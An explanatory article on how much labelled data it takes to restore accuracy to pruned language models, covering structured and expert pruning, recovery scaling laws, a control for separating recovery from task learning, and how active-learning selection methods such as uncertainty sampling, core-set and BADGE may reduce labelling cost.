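# How much labelled data it takes to restore a pruned language model, and whether active learning lowers the cost

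## Pruning, recovery fine-tuning and the cost of labels

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Pruning deletes some of those weights from the trained model so that it uses less memory or runs faster, but this usually makes it less accurate. Recovery fine-tuning is further training that restores part of the pruned model's lost accuracy. Researchers also call it healing, re-alignment or post-training.

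Most people who prune a model are entitled to do so and want to run it on cheaper hardware. But someone who holds a copy of the weights without permission to reuse them could follow the same steps, cutting the model down to what one task needs and fine-tuning the rest. Fine-tuning takes examples with correct answers, and if people have to supply those answers, the cost of paying them is a possible barrier to restoring the model. Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and colleagues (2025) describe this scenario in detail in *Exploiting the Experts*. Their attacker can read the model's weights, has inputs from the task of interest and can afford only a small number of labels. They argue that active learning, in which a model's own outputs determine which examples people label next, lowers the barrier further, and they test the idea on pruned Mixtral models.

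### What pruning deletes

The smallest unit that can be pruned is a single weight, which in practice is set to zero. This leaves the matrix the same size, and *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) reports no relevant gain in speed or memory from this kind of pruning, even with specialised software. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026), however, states that real speedups are possible on special hardware or with code written for sparse matrices. A compromise is to fix the positions of the zeros, for instance two in every four neighbouring weights, so that a chip built for the pattern can skip them.

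Structured pruning removes whole parts of a model, which leaves any computer with less to store and compute. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which passes information between tokens, and a feedforward block, which transforms each token separately. Many methods remove entire layers, choosing the ones that least change the vectors passing through them; *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) cites evidence that many layers are redundant enough for this. Other methods keep every layer but make it narrower. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss (the model's prediction error) to estimate how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. They add up the results for each attention head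 or feedforward channel and remove those with the lowest totals. Structured pruning tends to reduce accuracy more than zeroing single weights does, as He, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *PASER*, so it depends more heavily on recovery.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models offer something else to delete. Where an ordinary layer has one feedforward block, an MoE layer has several in parallel, the experts, together with a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mixtral of Experts*, has 32 layers with eight experts each and uses two experts per token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the two highest scores and turns them into weights that sum to one by means of a softmax. Suppose the two best scores are 2.0 and 1.0. The weights come out at 0.73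 and 0.27, and the layer's output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's. In general, with g for the weights and E for the experts,

y = g₁(x)·E₁(x) + g₂(x)·E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)·Eₙ(x)

where g is zero for every expert that the router did not pick. Only about 13 billion of Mixtral's 47 billion parameters therefore work on any one token, though all 47 billion have to sit in memory. The word "expert" suggests a division by subject, and here it misleads: Jiang and colleagues found nearly the same routing for scientific preprints, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Mistral AI, the developer, released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may prune it, and in the experiment on unauthorised reuse it stands in for a model whose owner would object.

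Newer models have many more experts. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 512 experts per layer and uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) report in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* that experts hold 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. They calculate that deleting half the experts would cut the model's memory footprint from about 240 GB to 125 GB.

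Developers run sample inputs through the model, score each expert on how the model uses it, and delete those with the lowest scores. The simplest score counts how often the router picks an expert. REAP, a more refined score, multiplies the expert's router weight by the size of its output and averages the result over the tokens routed to that expert. After the deletion, the router uses the next-ranked expert instead. If the expert with score 1.0 in the example above is deleted and the next-ranked expert has a score of 0.5, the token gets a different second expert and the weights become 0.82 and 0.18. Tseng and colleagues treat the change of expert as the main source of error and the change in weights as typically small.

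### What recovery fine-tuning does

Recovery trains the pruned model without restoring the deleted parts. Each training step runs the pruned model on an input, compares its output with a target and adjusts weights to reduce the difference. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the surviving weights. LoRA, a very common method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes them and trains small matrices added alongside. Another approach trains the pruned model to reproduce the original model's output probabilities or its internal activations, layer by layer.

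Fine-tuning may restore some of a pruned model's performance by repairing its ability to follow instructions rather than by replacing lost knowledge. When Salim and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in steps, instruction following declined first. With 30% pruned, the model's score on a test of obeying explicit instructions had dropped from 0.74 to 0.41. Scores for knowledge and reasoning fell more slowly and were still over half their original level with 50% pruned. The researchers attribute much of the loss on other tasks to the model failing to answer in the expected form, or at all. If they are right, fairly general training data can repair some of the damage. Their evidence comes from one family of models, and they did each training run only once.

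### Four things that papers call data

Calibration data are the sample inputs used to decide what to prune. They need no labels, and a very small number can be enough. Salim and colleagues used 32 examples from each dataset for pruning and 1.5 million tokens from each for recovery. But *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) warns that a different calibration set can change which parts of the model look redundant.

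Raw text, such as books or encyclopedia articles, also needs no annotator, because the model predicts each token from those before it and the correct answer is the token that follows. Guha Neogi and colleagues count 50,000 and 30,000 "labeled tokens" for fine-tuning on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, but nobody had to label them. Using fewer of those tokens saves computation and perhaps some data collection.

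The expensive examples are those that people label, for instance by marking a film review as positive or negative or by writing a summary of an article. The label budget is the number of these labels that a project has to obtain.

A model can also write the answers, which takes computer time. In self-distillation, the original model writes them and the pruned model trains on them. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) used this method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, training each pruned model on solutions that its unpruned version had generated.

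Labels have a human labelling cost only when people supply them, and a "data budget" often refers to something else. He et al., for instance, choose a limited number of instructions from a collection that already includes an answer to each one. This limit keeps training short, but it would not reflect the cost of annotation unless someone first had to pay for the whole collection.

### Measuring recovery and savings

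Write A0 for the original model's score on some test, Ap for the score after pruning, and A(n) for the score after recovery fine-tuning on n labelled examples. The recovered fraction is

R(n) = (A(n) − Ap) / (A0 − Ap)

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. An early result gives a feel for it. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) set half the weights of LLaMA-7B to zero, and mean accuracy over seven tasks went from 59.99 to 54.21. Twelve hours of LoRA training raised it to 56.53, a recovered fraction of 0.40. Three days of full fine-tuning reached 58.15, or 0.68.

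Similar recovered fractions can leave very different gaps, depending on how much performance pruning removed. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, the layer-pruned LLaMA model recovered from 0.9% to 51.5% on GSM8K, compared with 79.3% for the original. Its recovered fraction of 0.65 is close to the 0.68 above, but it remains nearly 28 points short of the original, while the other model was less than two points short.

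Measuring recovery against A0 can also overstate it, because the fine-tuning data may improve even an unpruned model. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Your Pruning*, measured this effect in models that take images as input. They deleted parts of the image input rather than parts of the model, but the same arithmetic applies. In one setting, pruning lowered the score on general and reasoning tasks to 92.5% of the original, and training then raised it to 103.9%. Relative to the original model, the recovered fraction was 1.52, which makes no sense as a share of a loss. After the same training, the unpruned model reached 106.0%, and relative to that score, the recovered fraction was 0.84.

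The label cost of a target R* is the smallest n for which R(n) reaches R*. The saving from active learning, compared with picking examples at random, is

saving = 1 − n_active(R*) / n_random(R*)

with the same R* in both places. Research on active learning has used this kind of measure for years. *Support Vector Machine Active Learning Algorithms with Query-by-Committee versus Closest-to-Hyperplane Selection* (2018) divides the labels that a method needs for a target score by the labels that a baseline needs, which is one minus the saving relative to that baseline. *Feature Alignment* (2024) takes the accuracy that active learning has reached, reads off the random-sampling curve how many labels would give the same accuracy, and computes the saving from the two counts. The result can be negative. In its image-classification tests, averaged over the rounds of labelling, one selection method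 saved 30% on ImageNet while another needed more labels than random sampling did on CIFAR-100, a saving of −14%.

An invented example shows why R* has to match. A model scores 90 before pruning and 70 after. Two teams label examples and fine-tune the pruned model, one choosing examples at random and the other by active learning. The random team stops at 10,000 labels and the active team at 6,000.

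| Labels | Random: score | Random: R | Active: score | Active: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 78 | 0.40 | 78 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 81 | 0.55 | 82 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 82 | 0.60 | 83 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 83 | 0.65 | 84 | 0.70 |
| 8,000 | 84 | 0.70 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 84 | 0.70 | – | – |

Both teams finish at 84, but the random sampling team reached that score at 8,000 labels, and its last 2,000 did not raise it. At R* = 0.70, active learning therefore saves 1 − 6,000/8,000, or 25%, of the labels. Comparing the end points gives 40% because it includes those last 2,000 labels. The saving is 20% at R* = 0.60, and there is none at R* = 0.40.

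Comparing only end points can also understate the saving. If the active team had finished above the random team, it would have passed the random team's final score before 6,000 labels, perhaps long before, and the saving at that score might be well over 40%. Estimating it would require the scores in between. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small change in score can also change the estimated saving a lot. If chance raised the random team's score at 6,000 labels by one point, to 84, the 25% saving would disappear, which is a good reason to repeat such runs several times.

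Counting labels also assumes that they all cost the same. *Feature Alignment* calculates the total cost as the number of labels times the price of one, plus the cost of training. But the price per label may rise when a method selects the inputs for which a model's predictions are least certain. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of work with wildlife recordings and camera-trap images, an expert can confirm a clear animal call in seconds, while an ambiguous one may take extensive analysis. Uncertainty-based methods tend to pick the ambiguous ones. Most experiments miss this extra cost because they only simulate the labelling, by revealing answers that the dataset already contains. In the invented example, the 25% saving would disappear if each of the active team's 6,000 labels took a third longer to produce.

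## How much data a pruned model needs to recover

Published recovery runs vary widely in size. *P2 Law* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts one pruning method that fine-tunes on 50,000 instruction examples with another that trains on 627 billion tokens of general text. Some of this variation reflects how much of the model the developers removed, which parts they removed, which ability they want to restore, and whether they considered the target task when choosing what to delete. A pruned model may need no recovery data if developers delete only what the task does not use, but it may still perform well below the original after a long training run if they delete half the model without regard to the task.

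### A scaling law for recovery

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Chen and colleagues fitted one for recovery fine-tuning, using six models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They removed whole layers (depth pruning), narrowed the vectors that pass between layers (width pruning), or set two in every four neighbouring weights to zero. They then trained the surviving weights on raw web text, with 0.5 billion tokens for the smaller models and 1 billion for the larger ones. Their formula is

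L = L₀ + (1/ρ)^γ · (1/N₀)^δ · (N_C/N₀^α + D_C/D^β + E)

where L is the pruned model's loss after recovery. It has four inputs: the original model's loss L₀, its number of parameters N₀, the fraction pruned ρ and the number of recovery tokens D. The remaining letters are constants, which the researchers fitted separately for each model family and pruning method. Everything to the right of L₀ is excess loss, meaning loss that the original model did not have. D appears in only one term, so more data can shrink only part of the excess.

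The expression in the last bracket comes from an earlier scaling law for training models from scratch. Chen and colleagues found that dividing the excess loss by a power of ρ made the recovery curves for different pruning rates nearly coincide, so they added the factor in ρ.

For depth-pruned Llama-3 models, the published constants include γ = −1.08 and β = 0.23. The negative γ turns the first factor into ρ^1.08, so excess loss grows slightly faster than in proportion to the fraction removed. The researchers pruned Llama-3.1-8B by 16% and by 33%. With the same number of recovery tokens, the law predicts that the 33% version has (0.33/0.16)^1.08, or about 2.2, times the excess loss of the 16% version. The paper gives no units for N₀ and D, so ratios like this one are safer than predictions of the loss itself.

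With the same constants, the returns from data diminish quickly. Using ten times as many tokens multiplies the data term by 10^−0.23, or 0.59, a cut of 41%. Another tenfold increase brings it down to 0.35 of its starting value, so the second step removes only 24% of that value and takes ten times as many additional tokens as the first.

By this fit, the version with 33% removed would need more than 30 times as many tokens as the version with 16% removed to reach the same excess loss. If the data term were the only one in the bracket, the multiple would be 2.2^(1/0.23), or about 30. But the bracket also contains the size term and E, which are both positive and which more data doesn't reduce, so the multiple is higher. If the lightly pruned model has trained for long enough, the heavily pruned one can never catch up.

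The formula fits most of the runs well. R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula explains, is 0.97 for depth-pruned Llama-3 models and 0.98 for depth-pruned Qwen-2.5 models. For width-pruned Llama-3 models it is −1.30, which means the formula predicts the loss less accurately than the average loss would. Chen and colleagues trace this failure to Llama-3.1-8B, on which width pruning did unusually badly. They suspect that the importance scores of its channels are too similar to identify the unimportant ones.

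They also tested how far the law extrapolates. With that one case left out, a law fitted to the first 80% of each depth- or width-pruning run predicted the rest with an R² of at least 0.93. This is a modest test, because the full run has only 1.25 times as many tokens as the part used for fitting. Predictions for a larger model based on smaller ones were less accurate, with a negative R² in two of three tests. The predicted curves still had roughly the right slope, which Chen and colleagues argue is enough to decide when further training is no longer worthwhile. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so applying the constants to today's much larger models would be guesswork.

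The law's more basic limitation for a label budget is that D counts tokens of raw text, which nobody has to label, and L measures how well a model predicts the next token. Salim and colleagues warn that such measures are unreliable for pruned models, because a model can assign reasonable probabilities to individual tokens and still write incoherent answers.

### Abilities recover at different rates

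Test scores after pruning follow a different pattern for each kind of task. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, pruned ten models of 1.3 to 30 billion parameters by between 10% and 90%, using three methods. In the notation of the previous section, with r for the fraction pruned, their law is

Ap = A0 · P0 · (1 − r)^α

The exponent α, which is unrelated to the α in the P2 law, sets how steeply the score falls. P0 is a correction that improves the curve's fit. It can exceed 1 when a score holds steady under light pruning and then collapses. The researchers fitted the law to the pruned models, fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text, and fitted the law again. Setting r = 0.5 in the fitted curves gives the share of the original score that a half-pruned model keeps.

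| Type of test | α before recovery | α after recovery | Share kept at 50% pruned, before | Share kept at 50% pruned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.73 | 0.47 | 46% | 62% |
| Reasoning | 0.22 | 0.24 | 82% | 76% |
| Question answering | 2.42 | 2.39 | 27% | 25% |

Fine-tuning recovers about 30% of the language-modelling performance lost to pruning. The curves for reasoning and question answering are, if anything, slightly lower after fine-tuning.

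The comparison favours language modelling, however. The researchers trained on Wikipedia text, and one of their two language-modelling tests also uses it. They did not try fine-tuning on questions with answers, which might have raised the question-answering score more. "Question answering" here means a single test, CoQA, in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. When Sengupta and colleagues pruned GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, they added a second test, CommonsenseQA. Its score declined gradually, with an α of 0.52 compared with 3.53 for CoQA. The apparent fragility of question answering may therefore be specific to CoQA or to tests like it. The researchers present the recovery result as an illustration, not a theory of recovery.

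Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on loss alone. Training on 1,000 samples recovered a good part of the lost language-modelling performance but did not improve the CoQA score.

### Recalibration and relearning

*Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on data requirements because it varied the amount of recovery data. The researchers pruned the language part of three models that answer questions about images: LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Mini-InternVL-Chat-4B and Bunny-v1.0-3B. They then trained each pruned model on 5%, 10%, 20% or all of the instruction data that the model's developers had originally used. They trained it to reproduce the answers in the data and to match the original model's internal vectors.

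With up to 45% of the language part removed, 5% of the data gave over 90% of the full-dataset score. At 60% removed, the gap between partial and full data widened, and the researchers conclude that models pruned by more than 50% need the full dataset. They tested no other level above 50%, so the change could come anywhere between 45% and 60% and may well be gradual.

Five per cent is also a large number of examples. The LLaVA dataset has 665,000 examples and the Bunny dataset 695,000, so 5% of either is roughly 33,000 to 35,000 examples with answers. Annotating that many would be a large project if the answers did not already exist. Smaller samples might have been enough, but the researchers did not try any.

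A model can reach 90% of the full-data score without having a recovered fraction of 0.9. With 15% removed by width pruning, all three models kept over 90% of their original average score before any recovery training, so the threshold is of little use at that level. The result at 45% is more informative. With 45% of its language part removed, LLaVA kept only 32% of its original score, and recovery training brought it to 84%, a recovered fraction of 0.76. With 60% removed, it went from 7% to 78%, which is almost the same recovered fraction (0.77), although the model ended further below its original score.

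The researchers attribute the different data requirements to two kinds of repair. After mild pruning, the remaining weights still hold most of what the model learned, but each part receives slightly different inputs from those it was trained on. Recovery then mostly means adjusting the weights to the new inputs, and a small representative sample is enough to determine the direction of the adjustment. After heavy pruning, some of the computation is gone. Other weights have to replace it, which is closer to relearning and requires examples that cover much more of the task.

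Some of their other measurements support the first half of this account. A vision-language model contains a small projector that converts image features into vectors the language part takes as input. In LLaVA, the projector holds about 10 million of the 7 billion parameters. With 15% of the language part removed, training the projector alone restored every model to over 95% of its original performance. Training the language part as well made little difference when up to 30% was removed, but clearly helped beyond 40%.

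The researchers also compared LLaVA's scores with and without images. At 15% pruning, the average score fell by 9.1% with images, from 53.70 to 48.80, and by 3.5% with text alone, from 40.30 to 38.87 (the study's table gives this second loss as 1.07%). At 45%, both averages had fallen by more than half. Light pruning therefore seems to have disturbed the link between image and text more than the language ability, and a small projector can repair that link.

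The evidence for relearning is less direct. Salim and colleagues ranked the attention heads and feedforward channels of a Llama model by importance before and after pruning. For the parts that survived, the two rankings correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 when 10% of the model was pruned, and at 0.69 to 0.77 when half was pruned. This fits the idea that heavy pruning changes the roles of the remaining parts. But the researchers measured this before recovery, so the result cannot show that training builds replacements for what was lost.

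Recovery depends on what the developer removes as well as how much. When the vision-language researchers removed 15% of LLaVA's language part as whole layers, it kept 72% of its original score, compared with 91% when they narrowed the layers instead. Training then brought the model with missing layers back to 98%. Across the three models, removing layers gave slightly better results after training when up to 30% was removed, while narrowing them did at least as well from 45% upwards. The researchers' explanation is that removing a layer passes unfamiliar vectors to the next one, which training corrects easily, but training cannot replace the depth that long chains of reasoning may require. The drop in score straight after pruning is therefore a poor guide to how much recovery data a model will need.

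### What very short recovery runs achieve

Salim and colleagues used far less data, sampling about 1.5 million tokens from each dataset. They pruned a Llama model by 10% to 50% and varied the pruning data, the recovery data and the order of the two steps. During recovery, they had the pruned model generate its own answers and trained it to match the probabilities that a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, assigned to each token.

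The order of pruning and training hardly mattered. Pruning first beat training first in 31 of 45 matched comparisons, but the average difference was only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the pruning data came from a single source, the difference was 0.003, which could easily be chance. Using the same loss function for pruning and recovery had no measurable benefit.

Recovery training achieved little. Averaged over pruning levels, general instruction data raised the overall score by 0.010, a mixture of instructions and maths problems by 0.009, and maths problems alone by 0.005. By comparison, pruning by 30% with maths problems as the pruning data had lowered the overall score from 0.656 to 0.476. Instruction following was the exception: in a model with half its prunable structure removed, again using maths problems as the pruning data, recovery training on instructions raised the instruction-following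 score from 0.309 to 0.403, compared with 0.764 for the original model.

GSM8K has about 8,500 maths problems, so one pass through it in batches of 256 amounts to at most 34 weight updates. Chen and colleagues made about 3,800 updates in their longer runs, with a learning rate 20 times as high. In a separate experiment, Salim and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 2.5 million tokens of general data, and no reported score changed by as much as 0.01. The training seems to have been too brief and too gentle to change the model much. The small gains may therefore show little about how much data recovery takes, and it would be a mistake to infer from them that pruned models are nearly impossible to repair.

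Their analysis of wrong answers is more useful for this question. An automatic check flagged answers that were highly repetitive or stuck in a loop. It flagged 0.3% of the original model's answers to the GSM8K problems and 27% of the answers from models with 50% pruned. Fairly general training data might repair this part of the damage, but such answers made up only about 30% of the failures at that pruning level. The other 70% passed the check as coherent but were still wrong, and the check is crude because fluent nonsense also passes it.

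### Pruning that leaves little to repair

In the same experiments, the data used for pruning mattered far more than the data used for recovery. Salim and colleagues removed 20% of the model, using either 32 maths problems or 32 passages from books as calibration data to choose what to remove. The original model scored 0.723 on GSM8K. The version pruned on maths problems scored 0.630, and the version pruned on books scored 0.077. Recovery training on maths did not help the version pruned on books, which finished at 0.060.

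Pruning for maths did not visibly damage other abilities either. On tests of general knowledge and science, the maths-pruned model scored 0.453 and the book-pruned model 0.431. Mathematical content alone therefore probably does not explain the contrast. The maths examples are questions with worked answers, while the books are continuous prose, so pruning with the maths examples may also have preserved the parts of the model used to answer questions. Pruning on questions from an unrelated subject would help to distinguish the two explanations.

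Mixture-of-experts models can be pruned more cleanly for a given task, because some of their experts may contribute almost nothing to it. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts in each layer. They ran between 1 and 100 coding problems through the model, ranked the experts by the average weight the router gave them, and kept the top 128 in each layer. Five problems were enough to identify over 90% of these experts, and 25 were enough to identify 99%.

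These percentages measure overlap between the sets of experts that different numbers of problems select, so they show that the ranking settles quickly, but not that it is correct. For the pruning itself, Dong and colleagues used a more elaborate score, which rates experts as REAP does but gives more weight to tokens whose vectors the experts change the most. They calculated it from 25 problems per domain and DeepSeek-R1's own answers, so the method needed no human-written answers. They did no recovery training.

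| How the 128 experts per layer were chosen | Average score over eight tests |
|---|---|
| All 256 experts kept | 67.20 |
| New score | 66.55 |
| Router weight | 56.49 |
| How often the router picks the expert | 31.59 |
| At random | 17.44 |

All the pruned versions in the table have had half their routed experts removed, yet their scores drop by anywhere from less than one point to nearly 50. The amount left to recover with data therefore depends on which experts were removed, ranging from almost nothing with the best selection to a great deal with a random one. The fraction pruned, ρ in the P2 law, cannot capture this difference by itself.

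When Dong and colleagues kept only 64 experts per layer, the average fell to 45.22, and the losses were very uneven. The model still scored 72.81 on the 2024 papers of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 77.08 for the full model, but its score on US medical licensing questions dropped from 92.66 to 26.63. The 66.55 in the table comes from pruning separately for each domain. A single set of 128 experts per layer, used for every domain, averaged 61.47.

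A few examples would probably not work as well for Mixtral. Dong and colleagues attribute their result to the many small, specialised experts in DeepSeek-R1. When they removed experts that ranked highly only for science, the score on a graduate-level science test fell from 70.91 to 59.09, while the maths score did not fall. Mixtral has few experts, and they show little such specialisation. Deleting half of them is therefore more likely to remove experts the task needs and to make recovery fine-tuning necessary.

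The 5 and 25 coding problems and the 32 maths problems in these studies are calibration data, used to choose what to prune, rather than recovery data. In the vision-language study, that choice stopped improving after about 10 to 15 calibration examples, but 5% of the recovery data was still tens of thousands of examples. Some pruning methods need answers for their calibration data because they compute a loss on them, as Salim and colleagues did with maths problems, but they use only a few dozen examples.

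### Separating recovery from learning the task

Fine-tuning can improve even an unpruned model, so a rise in a pruned model's score may reflect recovery or new learning about the task. Fine-tuning the original model on the same examples provides a control that separates the two.

Yin and colleagues included this control in *Rescuing Your Pruning*, which allows a comparison of the original and pruned versions, each before and after training. They pruned visual tokens (pieces of the input image) rather than weights, so their figures do not show how much data a model with missing weights needs, but the same design works for weight pruning without changes.

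Write B(n) for the original model's score after fine-tuning on the same n examples. Before training, the pruned model trails the original by A0 − Ap. After both have trained, it trails by B(n) − A(n). The share of its disadvantage that training has removed is

C(n) = 1 − (B(n) − A(n)) / (A0 − Ap)

Salim and colleagues also trained their unpruned model, so the same calculation is possible for a model with missing weights. The first column of results in the table shows Yin and colleagues' results as a percentage of the original score. The other two columns come from Salim and colleagues, who used maths problems as the pruning data in both cases.

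| State | Visual tokens pruned | GSM8K, 20% of model pruned | Instruction following, 50% of model pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0.723 | 0.764 |
| Pruned | 92.5 | 0.630 | 0.309 |
| Pruned, then trained | 103.9 | 0.611 | 0.403 |
| Original, then trained | 106.0 | 0.712 | 0.748 |
| C(n) | 0.72 | −0.09 | 0.24 |

In the first case, the same training raised the pruned model's score by 11.4 points and the original's by 6.0, so the gap between them narrowed by 5.4 points, from 7.5 to 2.1. C(n) is therefore 0.72, lower than the 0.84 in the previous section, which includes gains from newly learned material.

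On GSM8K, recovery training on maths problems slightly lowered the scores of both the original and the pruned model, so there is no sign of either recovery or learning. On instruction following, training on general instructions slightly lowered the original model's score but raised the pruned model's by 0.094. This looks like recovery, because new learning would not easily explain a gain in the pruned model alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the small negative value for GSM8K may be due to chance.

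The calculation assumes that both models learn the same amount from the same examples. A heavily pruned model may have less capacity for new material, in which case C(n) counts slower learning as failed recovery. The opposite problem arises on a test where the original already scores close to the maximum, because it has little room to improve. The control needs no extra labels, but it requires fine-tuning the full-sized model, which may be impossible for someone who pruned it because it did not fit on their hardware.

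The control matters more when the recovery data can teach the model a new task. The vision-language researchers reused data on which their models had already trained, and Chen and colleagues used general web text, so neither group's models had much chance to learn a new task. Suppose instead that a pruned model needs 2,000 labelled film reviews to reach a useful accuracy. If the original model would have needed the same 2,000, the labels are needed to learn to classify reviews, and pruning has not increased the number required.

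## How active learning chooses which examples to label

Someone who needs 2,000 labelled film reviews to fine-tune a pruned model can usually find many times that number without labels. Which of these they send to annotators affects how much the model improves. Active learning selects reviews in rounds, using the model's outputs to estimate which labels will help most, rather than sampling at random.

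### The loop

The usual starting point is an unlabelled pool, a large collection of inputs without answers. Guha Neogi and colleagues fine-tune their pruned Mixtral models with this loop:

1. Run the pruned model on every input in the pool and compute an uncertainty score for each.
2. Send the b inputs with the highest scores to an annotator and add the answers to the labelled set.
3. Fine-tune the surviving experts on the labelled set for a fixed number of steps.
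4. Remove the newly labelled inputs from the pool, and start again unless the label budget has run out.

They do not state b, the number of inputs per round. For comparison, they also fine-tune on inputs drawn at random from the same pool.

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates the possible gain with 400 artificial points in two clouds, one for each class. A simple classifier reached 70% accuracy with 30 random labels and 90% with 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling. The example probably exaggerates the advantage, because the clouds are so far apart that a line midway between them classifies about 98% of points correctly, and 30 random labels would usually be enough to find a line close to it. The survey's other example, telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey, is more realistic. After 30 labels, accuracy averaged over ten splits of the data was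 73% with random sampling and 81% with uncertainty sampling.

### Scoring by uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling picks the inputs on which the model is least sure of its answer. In a classification task, the model gives each of the k possible classes a probability, and the most common score is the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Entropy, measured here in bits, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. A simpler score, the margin, is the probability of the most likely class minus that of the second most likely, so a small margin means high uncertainty.

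Suppose a pruned model classifies three film reviews as positive or negative.

| Review | Probability of the likelier class | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

If the budget covers only one label, active learning selects review A. The model's prediction for A is close to 50/50, so the label is likely to add new information. A label for review C would probably just confirm the model's prediction.

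With two classes, entropy and margin always rank inputs in the same order, but with three or more they can disagree. An input with class probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 has an entropy of 1.12 bits and a margin of 0.02. An input with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has an entropy of 1.57 bits and a margin of 0.10. Selecting by highest entropy therefore picks the second input, whose probability is spread over all three classes, while selecting by smallest margin picks the first, where two classes are nearly tied.

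Some other scores require much more computation. In query by committee, several models trained on the same labels each predict a label for every input, and the annotator labels the inputs on which the predictions differ most. Another method estimates how much labelling a given input would reduce the model's future error. It retrains the model for every candidate input and every possible label, which would be impractical for a model with billions of weights.

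### Redundant batches, core-set and BADGE

Step 2 of the loop ranks inputs individually and takes the top b, ignoring overlap between them. If the pool contains 200 nearly identical reviews of the same film, all with a probability of 0.52, they could fill a batch of 100. The first label might be useful, but the other 99 would add very little.

Settles warns that building a batch from the top-ranked examples often works badly. He reports that random batches generally did better, and that methods that also made the batch diverse generally did better than random. His evidence comes from small classifiers of the 2000s, so it may not apply to language models. But it shows that an uncertainty score can be sensible for picking single inputs and still produce poor batches.

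Uncertainty sampling also tends to pick outliers. A page of computer code in a pool of film reviews may get a high uncertainty score, but its label carries no information about the reviews. One remedy is to multiply each input's uncertainty score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, raised to a power that controls how much similarity counts.

Diversity methods instead choose inputs that cover the pool. The model computes a vector for each input, and similar inputs have vectors close together. The best-known method, core-set, aims to give every unlabelled input a labelled one nearby, as Jukić and Šnajder explain in *Smooth Sailing*. A standard shortcut is to repeatedly pick the input farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. If the vectors were single numbers, with a labelled input at 0 and unlabelled ones at 1, 2, 9 and 10, the procedure would first pick 10. It would then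 pick 2, because the input at 9 would already have a labelled neighbour close by. Core-set avoids near-duplicates, but it does not use the model's class probabilities and can select unusual inputs that the model already classifies correctly.

BADGE, which Ash, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines uncertainty and diversity. For each unlabelled input, it treats the model's most likely answer as the correct label and computes the gradient of the loss for the last layer, which gives the direction and size of the change that training on this label would make. The gradient is short when the model is confident, because the model's prediction is already close to the assumed label. With two classes, the gradient's length is proportional to one minus the top probability, so if the last layer receives similar vectors for reviews A, B and C, their gradient lengths are in the ratio 0.48 to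 0.30 to 0.05.

BADGE then builds the batch one input at a time, choosing each with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Two nearly identical reviews have nearly identical gradients, so once one is in the batch, the other has almost no chance of being chosen. Reviews with confident predictions all have gradients near zero, so rarely more than a few of them are chosen. The batch therefore consists mainly of inputs that differ from one another and that the model is uncertain about.

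Margatina (2024), in *Exploring Active Learning Algorithms for Data Efficient Language Models*, concludes from the literature that no selection method consistently outperforms the rest. Guha Neogi and colleagues cite both core-set and BADGE, but the loop they describe selects the b most uncertain examples and does nothing to prevent redundancy within a batch.

### Why fewer labels can be enough

In the standard theoretical example, which Settles uses and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) repeats, inputs are points on a line. Points to the left of an unknown threshold are negative, points to the right are positive, and the annotator never makes a mistake. The task is to place the threshold so that no more than 1% of inputs fall on the wrong side.

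Random sampling needs on the order of 100 labels to locate the threshold to within 1% of the pool, because most of the labelled points fall far from the threshold and add no new information. Active learning can use binary search. The annotator first labels the middle point of the pool. If it is positive, every point to its right must be positive too, so the threshold lies to its left and the next query is the middle of that half. Each label halves the range, so seven labels narrow it to 1/128 of the pool, which is less than 1%. Getting within 0.1% takes about 1,000 labels with random sampling and 10 with binary search. In general, for a permitted error rate of ε, the number of labels grows with 1/ε for random sampling and with log(1/ε) for binary search.

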